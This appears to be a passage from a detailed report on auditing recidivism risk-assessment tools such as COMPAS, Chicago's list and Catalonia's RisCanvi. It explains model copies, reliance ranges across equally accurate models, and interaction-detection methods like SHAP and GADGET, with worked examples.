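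However, the flat race curve cannot show whether the tool relies on race indirectly. The county formula from the start of this report shows why. A copy trained on data that include the address would show a flat curve for race, because the address explains every difference. A copy of the same formula trained without the address would score Black 30-year-olds with two prior arrests 1.2 points higher than white 30-year-olds with the same record. Tan and colleagues suggest that a copy's race curve can indicate both whether a tool uses race and whether it is biased without using it. But when the data include the proxies, as they did in Chicago with narcotics arrests and gang affiliation, the second effect appears in the proxies' curves instead of the race curve.

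A copy also describes only people who have a score. The Chicago Office of Inspector General noted that the demographic make-up of the list matched that of arrests in the city, and the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, objected that the list disproportionately covered people of colour. The curves cannot show this effect, because it comes from the rule for who gets a score. They also could not show that some of the arrests behind a score ended in acquittal or without charges.

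The Inspector General judged the scores unreliable. Nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019, and the data contained some crimes dated after the supposed offender's death. Police also misunderstood the list. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people on it were gang members or associates, but 16.3% were confirmed as members in the data. A sixth version, launched in January 2019, dropped narcotics arrests and gang affiliation, and the department closed the programme on 1 November that year. As late as August 2019 the institute had still not given the department the model, so police could not recompute the scores they had been using.

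### The curves for COMPAS

For COMPAS, Tan and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 6,172 defendants, with six features: age, race, sex, number of prior offences, degree of the charge and length of stay in jail. The table describes four of these features.

| Feature | Copy of COMPAS compared with the outcome model |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | Curves agree over most of the range |
| Age 20 to 70 | Curves agree |
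| Age 18 and 19 | Copy shows low risk, outcome model shows the highest risk of any age |
| Age over 70 | Curves differ |
| Race | Copy places Black defendants higher and white defendants lower than the outcomes support |
| Sex | Copy places women higher and men lower than the outcomes support |

The findings for race and sex point in the same direction as those from ProPublica's regression, but the design is cleaner. It models scores and outcomes separately, whereas ProPublica combined them in one equation, and its flexible curves avoid ProPublica's coarse age groups. When the researchers repeated the comparison with ordinary regression models, the differences at the two ends of the age range disappeared, because those models fit a single slope across all ages.

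The results for the youngest and oldest defendants are based on few people. About 3% of the sample (some 185 defendants) were between 18 and 20, and about 0.5% (31) were over 70. Tan and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the result in the youngest group. When they allowed pairwise terms, they found strong interactions between very young age and sex, charge and length of stay. If COMPAS handles such interactions poorly, it may have to score all very young defendants lower to avoid overrating some of them.

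None of the copies matched COMPAS closely. The best had a typical error of 2.00 points on the scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better, at 2.02. If scores were spread evenly over the scale, guessing the average for everyone would give an error of 2.9, so by that rough measure the best copy accounts for about half of the variation in COMPAS scores. An error of 2 points is enough to move someone from a low score of 4 to a medium score of 6. The outcome model was also weaker than Chicago's, with an AUC of 0.74, or 0.75 with pairwise terms.

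### A test for missing inputs

The copy may have fit poorly because the researchers had too few defendants or too few facts about them. To find out which, they added about 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcome. The copy's error fell only from 2.0 to 1.98. It rose only to 2.1 when they trained on as few as 1,000 people, so more defendants would have helped little.

Tan and colleagues then tested more directly for inputs missing from their data. Suppose that a tool uses drug addiction, that addiction predicts new arrests, and that the auditor has no data on it. The copy will mispredict the scores of addicted defendants, and the outcome model will tend to mispredict new arrests for the same people, so the two models' errors should be correlated. If the correlation is close to zero, the data probably contain every important input.

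| Score | 95% interval for the correlation of errors (Pearson) |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Chicago list | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| New York weapon formula | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Two other measures of correlation gave similar results. The researchers concluded that ProPublica's data probably lack features that COMPAS uses. The correlation is weak, as Tan and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version, and it could have another cause. Older people with no record are easy for both models to predict, since they usually get low scores and are seldom arrested again, while people in the middle of the range are harder. The models' errors could therefore be correlated even if the data were complete. Still, the conclusion fits the finding by Rudin and colleagues that 22 of the questionnaire items behind the general score are missing from the public data.

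The test can detect a missing input only if the tool uses that input and the input also predicts the outcome. A questionnaire item that raised people's scores without predicting arrests would not show up in the correlation, so the test would miss the kind of item that an auditor looking for bias would most want to find.

### What a missing input does to the race curve

Comparing the two models offers some protection against missing inputs. In the earlier example, the auditor has no employment data, and 40% of the county's Black defendants are out of work, compared with 20% of white defendants of the same age and record. If being out of work raises the chance of a new arrest by 10 percentage points, the outcome model shows Black defendants 0.2 × 10 = 2 points higher. If the secret score also adds 10 points for being out of work, the copy shows the same 2-point difference. The gap between the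 two models is then zero, whereas a regression on the scores alone would report an effect of race. The earlier version of the paper expresses the hope that the two models will make similar mistakes like these.

The mistakes cancel only if the tool gives the missing input the weight that the outcomes support. If the score adds 30 points for being out of work, the copy shows Black defendants 6 points higher and the gap is 4. The auditor then sees an excess for race, although the tool never received race and its fault is giving too much weight to employment. The excess does raise Black defendants' scores, and it counts as indirect reliance. But a county that checked the form for a race entry would find nothing to correct.

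The race gap in COMPAS shows only that, relative to white defendants who matched them on the other five features, Black defendants received higher scores than their recorded outcomes would support. Direct use of race could produce that gap, but so could giving too much weight to the answers about work, education or drugs. The transparent copy can't distinguish between these explanations.

### When a copy matches the scores but works differently

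A copy that reproduces every score could still misdescribe the original formula. Suppose that in some county every Black defendant lived in the North district and every white defendant lived elsewhere. A copy could match every score by using race, district or a mixture of both. An auditor couldn't tell from the data which one the original uses, because no defendant breaks the pattern, as a white defendant in the North would. An auditor allowed to query the formula could enter a made-up defendant of that kind and check the score.

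Rudin and colleagues raise this objection to copies of COMPAS trained on ProPublica's features. One copy was an additive model, and they think its form, a sum of curves, was probably right. They still reject the analysis because COMPAS's true dependence on the visible features may be "totally different" from what the copy shows. For example, if age is correlated with the missing questionnaire answers, the copy's age curve will partly reflect the effect of those answers.

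The youngest defendants may be an example of this. Tan and colleagues' copy shows low risk at ages 18 and 19. Rudin and colleagues fitted an age curve to the lowest scores at each age, and on that curve an 18-year-old gets 0.39 raw points more than a 25-year-old. Both can be right about the scores, because COMPAS may add points for youth while very young defendants score low on subscales missing from the data, such as substance abuse. The dip in the copy would then reflect who these defendants are rather than how COMPAS treats their age. The conflict remains open because Rudin and colleagues' curve also depends on unverified assumptions.

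Tan and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They argue that gaps are more likely to be meaningful when the copy is faithful and the outcome model is accurate, and that agreement on one feature, as with prior offences in COMPAS, should increase confidence in the gaps on others. They also point to the tests on known formulas. They treat a gap as a reason to investigate further, and accept that the comparison alone cannot identify its cause.

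The last reply is the strongest. The tests on known formulas are reassuring about Chicago, but the data in those tests contained every input, and the COMPAS data do not. Agreement on prior offences is also weak support, because two models can agree on one curve while a missing answer distorts another. Even a copy that cannot recover the formula can describe how scores differ between groups and whether recorded outcomes differ as much, so Rudin and colleagues go too far if they mean that such a copy has no value.

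The outcome model has a similar weakness, because its curves depend partly on the procedure used to fit them. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of fitting additive models to the COMPAS data. One procedure updates the curve for each feature in turn, as the tree-based method behind *Distill-and-Compare* does, and its curves showed an effect of race. Another updates only the curve that most improves the model at each step. Its curves showed almost no effect of race, because stronger features correlated with race had already absorbed it. The two models' overall prediction losses differed by only 0.5%. Using one procedure for both the copy and the outcome model keeps the comparison consistent, but the size of the race gap may still depend on which procedure the auditor picks.

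## How much equally accurate models can differ in their use of race and sex

The two additive models that disagreed about race in the COMPAS data differed in loss by only 0.5%. Such disagreement is a wider problem for audits, because an audit explains a single model, while many others usually predict about equally well from the same data and may use race to very different degrees. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. It matters most when an auditor trains a stand-in for a secret tool, because the explanation then depends on which of many good stand-ins the fitting procedure produced. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) names criminal justice as a field where mistakes about which features matter have led to confusion and accusations of racial bias.

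*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) proposed finding the whole range of reliance on a variable across accurate models, instead of measuring it in only one.

### Reliance as lost accuracy

Their measure for a single model starts with the model's ordinary prediction error. The auditor then shuffles one feature's values among people, leaving everything else the same, and measures the error again. The shuffled feature has the same distribution as before but carries no information about the outcome.

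reliance = error after shuffling / original error

A reliance of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature, and a reliance of 2 means shuffling the feature doubles the error. Fisher and colleagues average over all pairs of people, so the result does not depend on a single random shuffle. An auditor can also shuffle several features together, such as race and sex.

Suppose a county has records on 100 defendants and considers three rules for predicting who will be arrested again. The first flags everyone in the North district, the second flags every Black defendant, and the third flags only Black defendants in that district.

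| Defendants | Number | New arrests | District rule | Race rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, North | 40 | 32 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Black, South | 10 | 5 | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| White, North | 10 | 5 | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| White, South | 40 | 8 | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Errors | | | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Average errors with race shuffled | | | 26 | 50 | 38 |
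| Reliance on race | | | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.46 |

Half of the defendants are Black, so after race is shuffled, the race rule flags half of the defendants at random. It makes 50 errors on average, and its reliance is 50/26 = 1.92. The combined rule still flags no one in the South, where it misses 13 new arrests, but in the North it now flags half of the 50 residents at random and makes 25 errors. Shuffling race does not affect the district rule.

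The district rule nevertheless flags 40 of the 50 Black defendants and 10 of the 50 white ones. A model with a reliance of 1.00 can still rely heavily on race through a proxy, as can a model whose transparent copy shows a flat race curve. Fisher and colleagues also define a stricter version for correlated features, in which people swap values only with others who match them on every other feature. In the example, defendants would swap races only within their own district. The race rule would then make 35.6 errors on average, and its reliance would fall from 1.92 to 1.37. The lower figure measures how much race adds to the rule's accuracy beyond the information already in the district.

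The measure can also miss direct reliance, because it tracks lost accuracy, not changes in the score. Suppose race has no connection with new arrests, but a tool adds two points for being Black. Those points make its predictions worse, but shuffling race doesn't change the error, so the measured reliance is 1. An auditor can avoid this problem by using the tool's score as the outcome to predict, as Fisher and colleagues did with COMPAS.

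### The range across all good models

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models of a chosen type whose error stays within a stated margin of a reference model's error. In the example, every yes-or-no rule based on race and district makes at least 26 errors. Four rules make exactly 26. Three are in the table, and the fourth flags anyone who is Black or lives in the North. The fourth rule's reliance on race is also 1.46. With a margin of zero, the model class reliance for race therefore runs from 1.00 to 1.92.

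If the lower end of the range were well above 1, every good model would rely on the feature. An upper end close to 1 would mean that no good model relies on it much, so a developer could drop it with little loss of accuracy.

Real classes contain too many models to test individually, so Fisher and colleagues compute limits on reliance that hold for every model in the class. Suppose the auditor searches the class and finds that the original error and the shuffled error always add up to at least 60%. A model with an original error of e then has a shuffled error of at least 60% − e, and dividing by e gives a reliance of at least 60%/e − 1. If the auditor accepts only models with an error of 25% or less, each has a reliance of at least 60/25 − 1 = 1.4. The auditor tightens this limit by repeating the search with different weights on the two errors. A similar search gives the upper limit, which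 is harder to compute because some of the weights are negative. Both searches are feasible for linear models and some flexible extensions of them, but Fisher and colleagues left neural networks as an open problem.

If a secret model belongs to the class and its error on the data is within the margin, then by definition its reliance on race or sex, measured on those data, must lie within the limits. An auditor can therefore bound that reliance without access to the model's formula. A single transparent copy of the model gives only one possible value for it.

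The ranges for different features are also connected. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, record every good model's reliance on all features at once. In the county example, the race rule has a reliance of 1.92 on race and 1.00 on district, and the district rule has the reverse. A plot of the two therefore slopes downwards, so the county can expect that a model that relies less on one will tend to rely more on the other. When Dong and Rudin applied the method to data sets including ProPublica's, they found that a feature's importance could change dramatically between models of nearly equal accuracy.

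### The range for COMPAS

Fisher and colleagues analysed the COMPAS violence scores of 3,373 Black and white defendants in the Broward County data. They labelled three features "admissible" (age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony) and the other two, race and sex, "inadmissible". They did not intend these labels to be legally precise, and they acknowledged that a prior record can be a proxy for race.

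Their class of models predicts a person's score from his or her similarity to each of 500 reference defendants. Such models can fit curves and interactions that the auditor has not specified in advance. The researchers used the 500 to train a reference model and set the margin at 10% of its estimated error, then computed reliance on the other 2,873 defendants. To account for chance, they repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data.

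| Features shuffled together | Reference model | Range across good models | 95% interval from resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The lower end of 1.00 means that at least one model in the class reproduces the scores within the margin without relying on race or sex. Other models reproduce them about as well with a reliance of up to 1.56, so the scores do not prove that COMPAS uses or ignores these features. For age, record and charge, the lower end is 1.77, so every good model in the class relies on those features. This fits the finding by Rudin and colleagues that the score depends heavily on age.

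Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex play "somewhere between a null role and a modest role". The word "modest" is open to question. For a yes-or-no feature that adds the same amount d to everyone's predicted score, their formula for the best possible prediction reduces to

reliance = 1 + 2p(1 − p)d²/σ²

where p is the share of people with the feature and σ is the typical size of the prediction error. Suppose half the defendants are Black and σ is 2 points, about the error of the best transparent copy of COMPAS. If race accounted for all of the reliance, the reference model's 1.09 would correspond to a gap of about 0.8 points between Black and white defendants who match on the other features, and 1.56 would correspond to 2.1 points. This conversion is rough, since it takes its error from a different analysis, but a gap of 2 points can turn a low score into a medium one. The upper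 end of the range therefore rules out only a very large role for race.

Drawing conclusions about COMPAS itself from these models also requires an assumption. COMPAS is outside the class because of the missing questionnaire answers, so Fisher and colleagues assume that the class contains at least one good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on their unmeasured proxies. Nobody outside the company can check this, and it is a strong assumption for proxies. In the earlier employment example, being out of work adds a full point to a person's score, but a model without employment data detects only the average difference of 0.2 points between the groups.

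The researchers tested a similar assumption in simulations by fitting straight-line models to increasingly curved relationships. When the curvature was moderate, their intervals still covered the true reliance, while intervals from an ordinary resampling method had begun to fail. Both methods failed when the curvature was strong. The added protection made the intervals about two to four times as wide.

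The set of good models can also change when the data change slightly. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) gives an example on a scale where 0 means no reliance. In one resample of a data set, reliance on a feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that a model can be good without relying on it. In another resample, the range for the same feature was 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that all good models rely on it. The COMPAS range is therefore best read with its resampling intervals, which are wider and overlap slightly between the two groups of features.

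### Equally good models and the individual prisoner

The choice between good models matters to a defendant if it changes their label. In the county example, the three rules agree on 80 people. The label of the other 20, Black defendants in the South and white defendants in the North, depends on which rule the county adopts. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured such conflicts in three sets of recidivism data, two of them from COMPAS, where simple models were wrong in 33 to 38% of test cases. With error rates this high, two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people.

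Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied the problem in RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia introduced in its prisons in 2009. RisCanvi scores prisoners on 43 features, and staff consider the result when advising on parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo assembled data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted people as reoffenders if they committed a new offence within five years and went back to prison for it, which avoids treating an arrest as an offence. By this measure, 39% reoffended.

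The researchers then searched for simple points formulas that predicted reoffending well and had similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They also required that a worse entry on any feature never lower the score. They found 78 formulas whose balanced error (the average of the false positive and false negative rates) was within about one percentage point of the lowest they found.

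These formulas gave very different weights to the same features, yet gave most people the same label. For the 1,881 prisoners released in 2019, two formulas picked at random gave the same label 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same label to about 70% of prisoners. For the remaining 30%, roughly 560 people, two random formulas must have matched about 70% of the time on average, which corresponds to a split such as 64 formulas against 14. Most of these prisoners were close to the threshold between the two labels.

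Equally accurate models need not agree this much. Singh and Castillo proved the minimum level of agreement, which occurs when the models' errors are spread as evenly as possible over different people. For 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, about the error rate of the points formulas here, that minimum is roughly 54%. The observed agreement was much higher because the formulas tended to be wrong about the same people, so a unanimous label may still be wrong.

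The study does not measure how much each formula relies on nationality or sex. Neither is among the 43 features, although one item, being a victim of gender violence, applies only to women. Because the weights vary, an auditor who judges a possible proxy's importance from one formula could reach a different conclusion from another, even if both formulas give nearly everyone the same label.

### The lowest score as a rule for doubtful cases

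Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 formulas produces. With a yes-or-no label, a prisoner would count as a likely reoffender only if all the formulas gave that label. In idw's *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* (2026), a press release about the study, Singh says it would be hard to justify giving someone a higher score merely because one of several equally good models was chosen by chance.

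The proposal extends the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Spanish prison law requires a "probability judgment" before release, which Singh and Castillo interpret to mean that some doubt will remain. They also argue that prisoners usually cannot see the scoring rule, and so cannot show that an equally valid model would have rated them lower. The proposal would give them the lower rating automatically, without their having to object.

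The table gives the results for prisoners released in 2019.

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap in false positive rates between groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 |
| Boosted trees | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 |
| Single points formula | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 |
| Lowest-risk rule | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 |

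The near-equality between groups may owe something to luck, since the rule's gap in false positive rates was 14.2 points in the training data.

The obvious objection to the lowest-risk rule is public safety. Of the roughly 545 prisoners who reoffended, out of 1,881, it misses about 77 more than the single points formula does, though it also wrongly flags about 200 fewer people. Singh and Castillo accept the extra misses and note that RisCanvi misses far more. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how one weighs a wrongly delayed release against a new offence, and accuracy figures don't measure that.

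It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from resolving disagreement. Reoffenders made up 55% of the training data but only 29% of the test group, because the researchers could not yet confirm that anyone released between 2015 and 2018 had stayed out of prison for five years. Formulas trained on such data are likely to flag too many people, and Singh and Castillo accept that this partly explains the rule's success. Raising the threshold of a single formula might have worked about as well, but they did not test that. They tested only combining the formulas, choosing one at random for each person, and taking the highest score.

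The rule reduces the role of chance in choosing a model but does not remove it, because the lowest score depends on which formulas are in the pool. Adding a formula can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it. The 78 came from ten random starts of a search that ran out of time before it could prove any formula optimal, so another team could find a different pool and give some prisoners different labels. Singh and Castillo leave open whether some good formula that their search missed could reverse a given prisoner's label.

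The pool of models also determines whether the lowest-score rule relies on a protected characteristic. If the invented county applied the lowest-score rule to the district rule and the race rule, it would flag only the defendants flagged by both, who are Black residents of the North. These are the same defendants the combined rule flags, so the reliance on race is also 1.46, even though the district rule alone has none. An agency would therefore have to remove unacceptable models before looking for the lowest score.

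Singh and Castillo defend the rule for punitive decisions, where an excessive score harms the prisoner. But RisCanvi also informs rehabilitation programmes, and it follows a model of prison work in which people at higher risk receive more intensive help. A prisoner with an artificially low score could miss out on that help. Another problem arises if the prison retrains its formulas between two assessments, because the new ones may give less weight to the things the prisoner has improved.

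## Where ethnicity and gender change the prediction: an interaction analysis of COMPAS data

Model reliance gives one figure for a whole population, so an auditor cannot use it to tell which defendants a feature affects. Averaging feature effects can hide even more, because opposite effects cancel out. Herbinger and colleagues developed a way to find the groups in which effects differ, and tried it on the COMPAS scores from Broward County.

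### How opposite effects cancel

Suppose a model predicts the chance of a new arrest as

prediction = 0.40 + 0.06ab

where a is +1 for Black defendants and −1 for white defendants, and b is +1 for people with a record of drug offences and −1 for people with a record of property offences. The two features are independent and all values are equally common, so each of the four combinations covers a quarter of the defendants.

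| | Drug record | Property record | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| White | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Effect of changing white to Black | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |

The averages in the last column are the partial dependence on race, which is flat, but changing any one person's race changes their prediction by 0.12. If a court labelled everyone above 0.40 as high risk, changing any defendant's race would change their label.

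The statisticians Friedman and Popescu proposed a measure of such interactions in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). Their H-statistic compares a model's predictions with the sum of the separate partial dependences. In the version for one feature j against all the others,

H² = Σ [f(xᵢ) − PDⱼ(xᵢ) − PD₋ⱼ(xᵢ)]² / Σ f(xᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the data of person i, PDⱼ is the partial dependence on feature j, PD₋ⱼ is the partial dependence on all the other features together, and both sums run over everyone. The analyst first shifts each function so that its average is zero.

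In the example, the shifted prediction is 0.06ab and both partial dependences are zero. Each person therefore adds 0.06² = 0.0036 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so H² = 1, which means all the variation in the predictions comes from the interaction. For the model 0.40 + 0.06a + 0.06ab, H² would be 0.5, and for 0.40 + 0.06a + 0.06b it would be 0.

The H-statistic is a relative measure, which is a serious weakness in an audit. The model 0.40 + 0.001ab also has an H² of 1, although race moves its predictions by only 0.002. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, warns that the statistic becomes unstable when neither feature matters much, and that no critical values exist for deciding when it is large. This instability may explain why, in a test on simulated data in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), the H-statistic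 missed the true interaction and was highest for two pairs of features that had no influence on the outcome. An auditor should therefore read the H-statistic together with the individual curves, which show the effect in the model's own units.

### Accumulated local effects and SHAP values

Partial dependence has a second problem. It sets a feature to every value for every person, including values that hardly ever occur together, such as age 19 and 25 prior offences. The model has seen few such people, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid this. The method makes only small changes to each person's data and then adds up the results:

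ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = z] dz, from the lowest value of the feature up to x

The expression inside the integral is the average slope of the prediction among people whose actual feature value is z. In practice, the analyst divides the feature's range into intervals. For each person in an interval, the analyst computes the difference between the predictions at the interval's upper and lower ends. The analyst then averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right, usually shifting the resulting curve so that its average is zero.

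The four defendants in the invented county illustrate the calculation for prior arrests. The step from zero to one uses Carl, who has no arrests, and Anna, who has one. It adds 1 point for him and 2 for her, an average of 1.5. The step from one to two uses Ben, who has two arrests, and adds 2 points. The step from two to three uses Dina, who has three, and adds 1 point. Before centring, the ALE values for zero to three arrests are therefore 0, 1.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Partial dependence rises by 1.5 at every step because it averages over all four people each time, however far their real records are from the value being tested.

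ALE is preferable when features are strongly correlated, but opposite effects can still cancel out because it is an average. For a yes-or-no feature, it averages how much the prediction changes when the analyst switches each person's entry, and in the example above the result is zero. Herbinger and colleagues recommend methods like partial dependence for audits and debugging, because these methods show how the model responds to an input regardless of what usually accompanies it.

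SHAP values divide one person's prediction among the features. The rule comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. For p features, the share of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|W|! (p − |W| − 1)! / p!] × [f(W and j) − f(W)]

The sum runs over every set W of the other features, |W| is the number of features in W, and f(W) is the average prediction when only the features in W have the person's real values. The fractions weight the terms so that the SHAP value equals the average change in the prediction when feature j is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the person's features one at a time.

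In the example, the prediction for a Black defendant with a drug record is 0.46. The calculation starts from the average prediction, 0.40. Adding race first leaves the prediction at 0.40, and adding the record then raises it to 0.46. In the reverse order, the record changes nothing and race adds the 0.06. Race therefore contributes 0 in one order and 0.06 in the other, and its SHAP value is the mean of the two, 0.03. The record also gets 0.03, and the two values add up to the difference between this defendant's prediction and the average prediction.

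A SHAP dependence plot shows each person as a dot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Herbinger and colleagues add a curve for the average effect,

SD(x) = E[φⱼ(x)]

which they estimate by fitting a smooth line through the dots. In the example, the line for race is flat at zero, but there are dots at +0.03 and −0.03 for both Black and white defendants, so a careful reader would notice the interaction. The plot is preferable to partial dependence when the auditor wants to see individual variation, or wants shares that add up to each person's prediction.

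SHAP values can understate direct reliance. Changing the defendant's race from Black to white changes the prediction by 0.12, but the SHAP value for race changes by only 0.06, from +0.03 to −0.03. The other half of the change is attributed to the record, because SHAP divides an interaction equally among the features involved. If three features interact, each gets a third. An auditor who wants to know how much a person's race changes the prediction should use the ICE curve.

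*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes a refinement, SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from its joint effect with each of the other features. In the example, race's own effect would be zero and the entire 0.06 would be a joint effect. The paper also proposes a way to detect when a feature's effect reverses direction for a particular person, without knowing which other feature causes the reversal. Such reversals are the most likely to cancel out in an average.

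### Dividing people into groups with similar effects

These methods can show that an effect varies, but an auditor also needs to know for whom. GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects), a method from Herbinger and colleagues, searches for a few simple groups within which everyone's curve has nearly the same shape. Much like a decision tree, it repeatedly divides people in two.

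Suppose the auditor in the invented county wants to understand the effect of prior arrests and lets GADGET split people by age or district.

| Person | Age | District | Scores with 0, 1, 2, 3 arrests | Centred curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 22 | North | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| Ben | 40 | North | 0, 2, 4, 6 | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| Carl | 23 | South | 2, 3, 4, 5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Dina | 35 | South | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
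| Average | | | 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5 | −2.25, −0.75, 0.75, 2.25 |

1. **Centre the curves.** GADGET subtracts each curve's own average. Anna's scores are 2 points higher than Ben's because she is younger, but this difference has nothing to do with arrests. After centring, their curves are identical.
2. **Measure the spread.** At each number of arrests, GADGET takes the distance between every person's centred curve and the average curve, squares it and adds up the results. Anna's distances are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, which gives 1.25. The other three people also contribute 1.25 each, so the total is 5.
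3. **Try every split.** Dividing the defendants at age 25 puts one steep and one shallow curve in each group, and the total spread remains 5. Dividing them by district puts identical curves together, and the spread falls to 0. GADGET chooses the district.
4. **Repeat within each group, then stop.** Here nothing is left to remove.

In general, the spread of feature j in a group A is

Rⱼ(A) = Σ [hᵢ(x) − h̄(x)]²

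where hᵢ is the centred curve of person i, h̄ is the average curve in the group, and the sum runs over everyone in the group and every value x. When the auditor is interested in several features, GADGET adds up their spreads and chooses the split that makes the total smallest. A limit on the number of levels keeps the groups few. Another rule stops the search when a new split would remove less than a set fraction of what the previous split removed. The final measure of success is the share of the original spread that the groups have eliminated.

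Centring ensures that the spread reflects only interactions. Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will reduce the spread to zero if the features available for splitting include all those that interact with the features of interest. The prediction within each group is then a sum of curves for the features of interest, and the average curve describes everyone in the group.

The method also works with ALE, where it compares slopes, and with SHAP values. The choice matters when features are strongly correlated. In 30 simulated runs with a neural network and two features correlated at 0.9, GADGET first split on the wrong feature in 30% of runs with partial dependence, 3% with SHAP values and none with ALE. At correlations up to 0.7, the results were almost the same. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) defends partial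 dependence for this purpose, arguing that real interactions increase the spread even where correlation distorts the curves. The simulation suggests a limit to that defence, since a high spread can still lead to a split on the wrong feature.

An auditor should also consider which features to allow for splitting. In the model 0.40 + 0.06ab, dividing people by either type of record or race removes all the spread. But after a split by race, an auditor can't compare races within a group made up only of Black defendants. An auditor investigating race can avoid this by allowing splits only on the other features, which GADGET permits.

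A few sharply divided groups may also describe a gradual change poorly. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *GRANITE*, a generalisation of GADGET, that the approach works best when effects change abruptly and may need many groups when they change smoothly. Age is an obvious case of smooth change, so a boundary at a particular age is unlikely to mark an abrupt change in how a model treats people.

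### Checking whether an interaction is more than noise

Flexible models pick up accidental patterns, so almost every feature's curves will show some spread. Herbinger and colleagues use a permutation procedure, PINT, to decide which features to give to GADGET. The analyst shuffles the outcomes among the people in the data, which breaks every link between the features and the outcome but keeps the correlations among the features. The analyst then trains the same type of model on the shuffled data and measures the spread of each feature's curves. Any spread must come from noise or from correlations among the features.

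With 200 shuffles and a 5% threshold, a feature passes if its spread in the real model is greater than the 191st smallest of the 200 shuffled results. In one simulation, two of four features interacted, a third was almost a copy of one of them, and the fourth was irrelevant. PINT selected the two interacting features in nearly every run, while the H-statistic was above zero even for the irrelevant one.

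Herbinger and colleagues call PINT a detection procedure rather than a formal test, because shuffling the outcomes creates only one of the many situations in which a feature has no interactions. They also show that it can give too many false alarms when features depend strongly on each other. In their example, the outcome depended on a complicated function of one feature, and a second feature almost exactly equalled that function. The model could use the second feature as a shortcut, and PINT then flagged that feature much more often than 5% of the time. Flagging it would be a mistake in a study of what causes crime, but it could be useful in an audit, because the model may be using the second feature.

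PINT requires retraining the model hundreds of times, so an auditor who can only query a finished tool cannot use it on that tool. The auditor can use it on a stand-in model they have trained themselves, as in the application to COMPAS.

### Four groups of defendants

Herbinger and colleagues used the same 3,373 Black and white defendants as the earlier analysis of the range of good models, and the same five features: age, number of prior offences, felony or misdemeanour charge, race and sex. They trained a support vector machine, a flexible type of classifier, to predict whether COMPAS had rated each person's risk of violent reoffending as high or low. They used partial dependence because the features were not highly correlated.

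On average, predicted risk fell with age. It rose steeply with the number of prior offences up to about ten, then declined slightly. The type of charge made little difference. Average predicted risk was slightly higher for Black than for white defendants, and for women than for men. But the individual curves varied widely around these averages, and all five features passed PINT with 200 permutations.

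GADGET first divided the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior offences, between four and five. Dividing them into these four groups removed 86% of the spread.

| | Up to about 32 years old | Over about 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer prior offences | Risk starts high and falls quickly with age; **larger gaps by race and sex** | Risk is low; slight gaps |
| Five or more prior offences | Risk is high and falls slowly with age; slight gaps | Risk continues to fall slowly with age; **larger gaps by race and sex** |

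The type of charge followed the same pattern, with larger differences in the same two groups. An auditor who relied on the overall averages would have reported that race and sex hardly affect the predictions, and would have missed the people whose predictions they affect most.

The strongest interaction was between age and number of prior offences. It is probably not specific to one type of model, because *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) found the same interaction in a random forest trained to predict high COMPAS scores. In that study, one white man's high predicted score was mainly due to the combination of his youth and a moderate number of prior offences, while one Black woman's long record seemed to be enough by itself to explain hers.

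The exact boundaries are less certain. When Herbinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with SHAP values, the first split was the same and the groups removed 87% of the spread, but the cutoff between shorter and longer records moved from 4.5 to 2.5 prior offences. A 40-year-old with three prior offences is therefore in the shorter-record group in the original analysis but in the longer-record group in the SHAP analysis.

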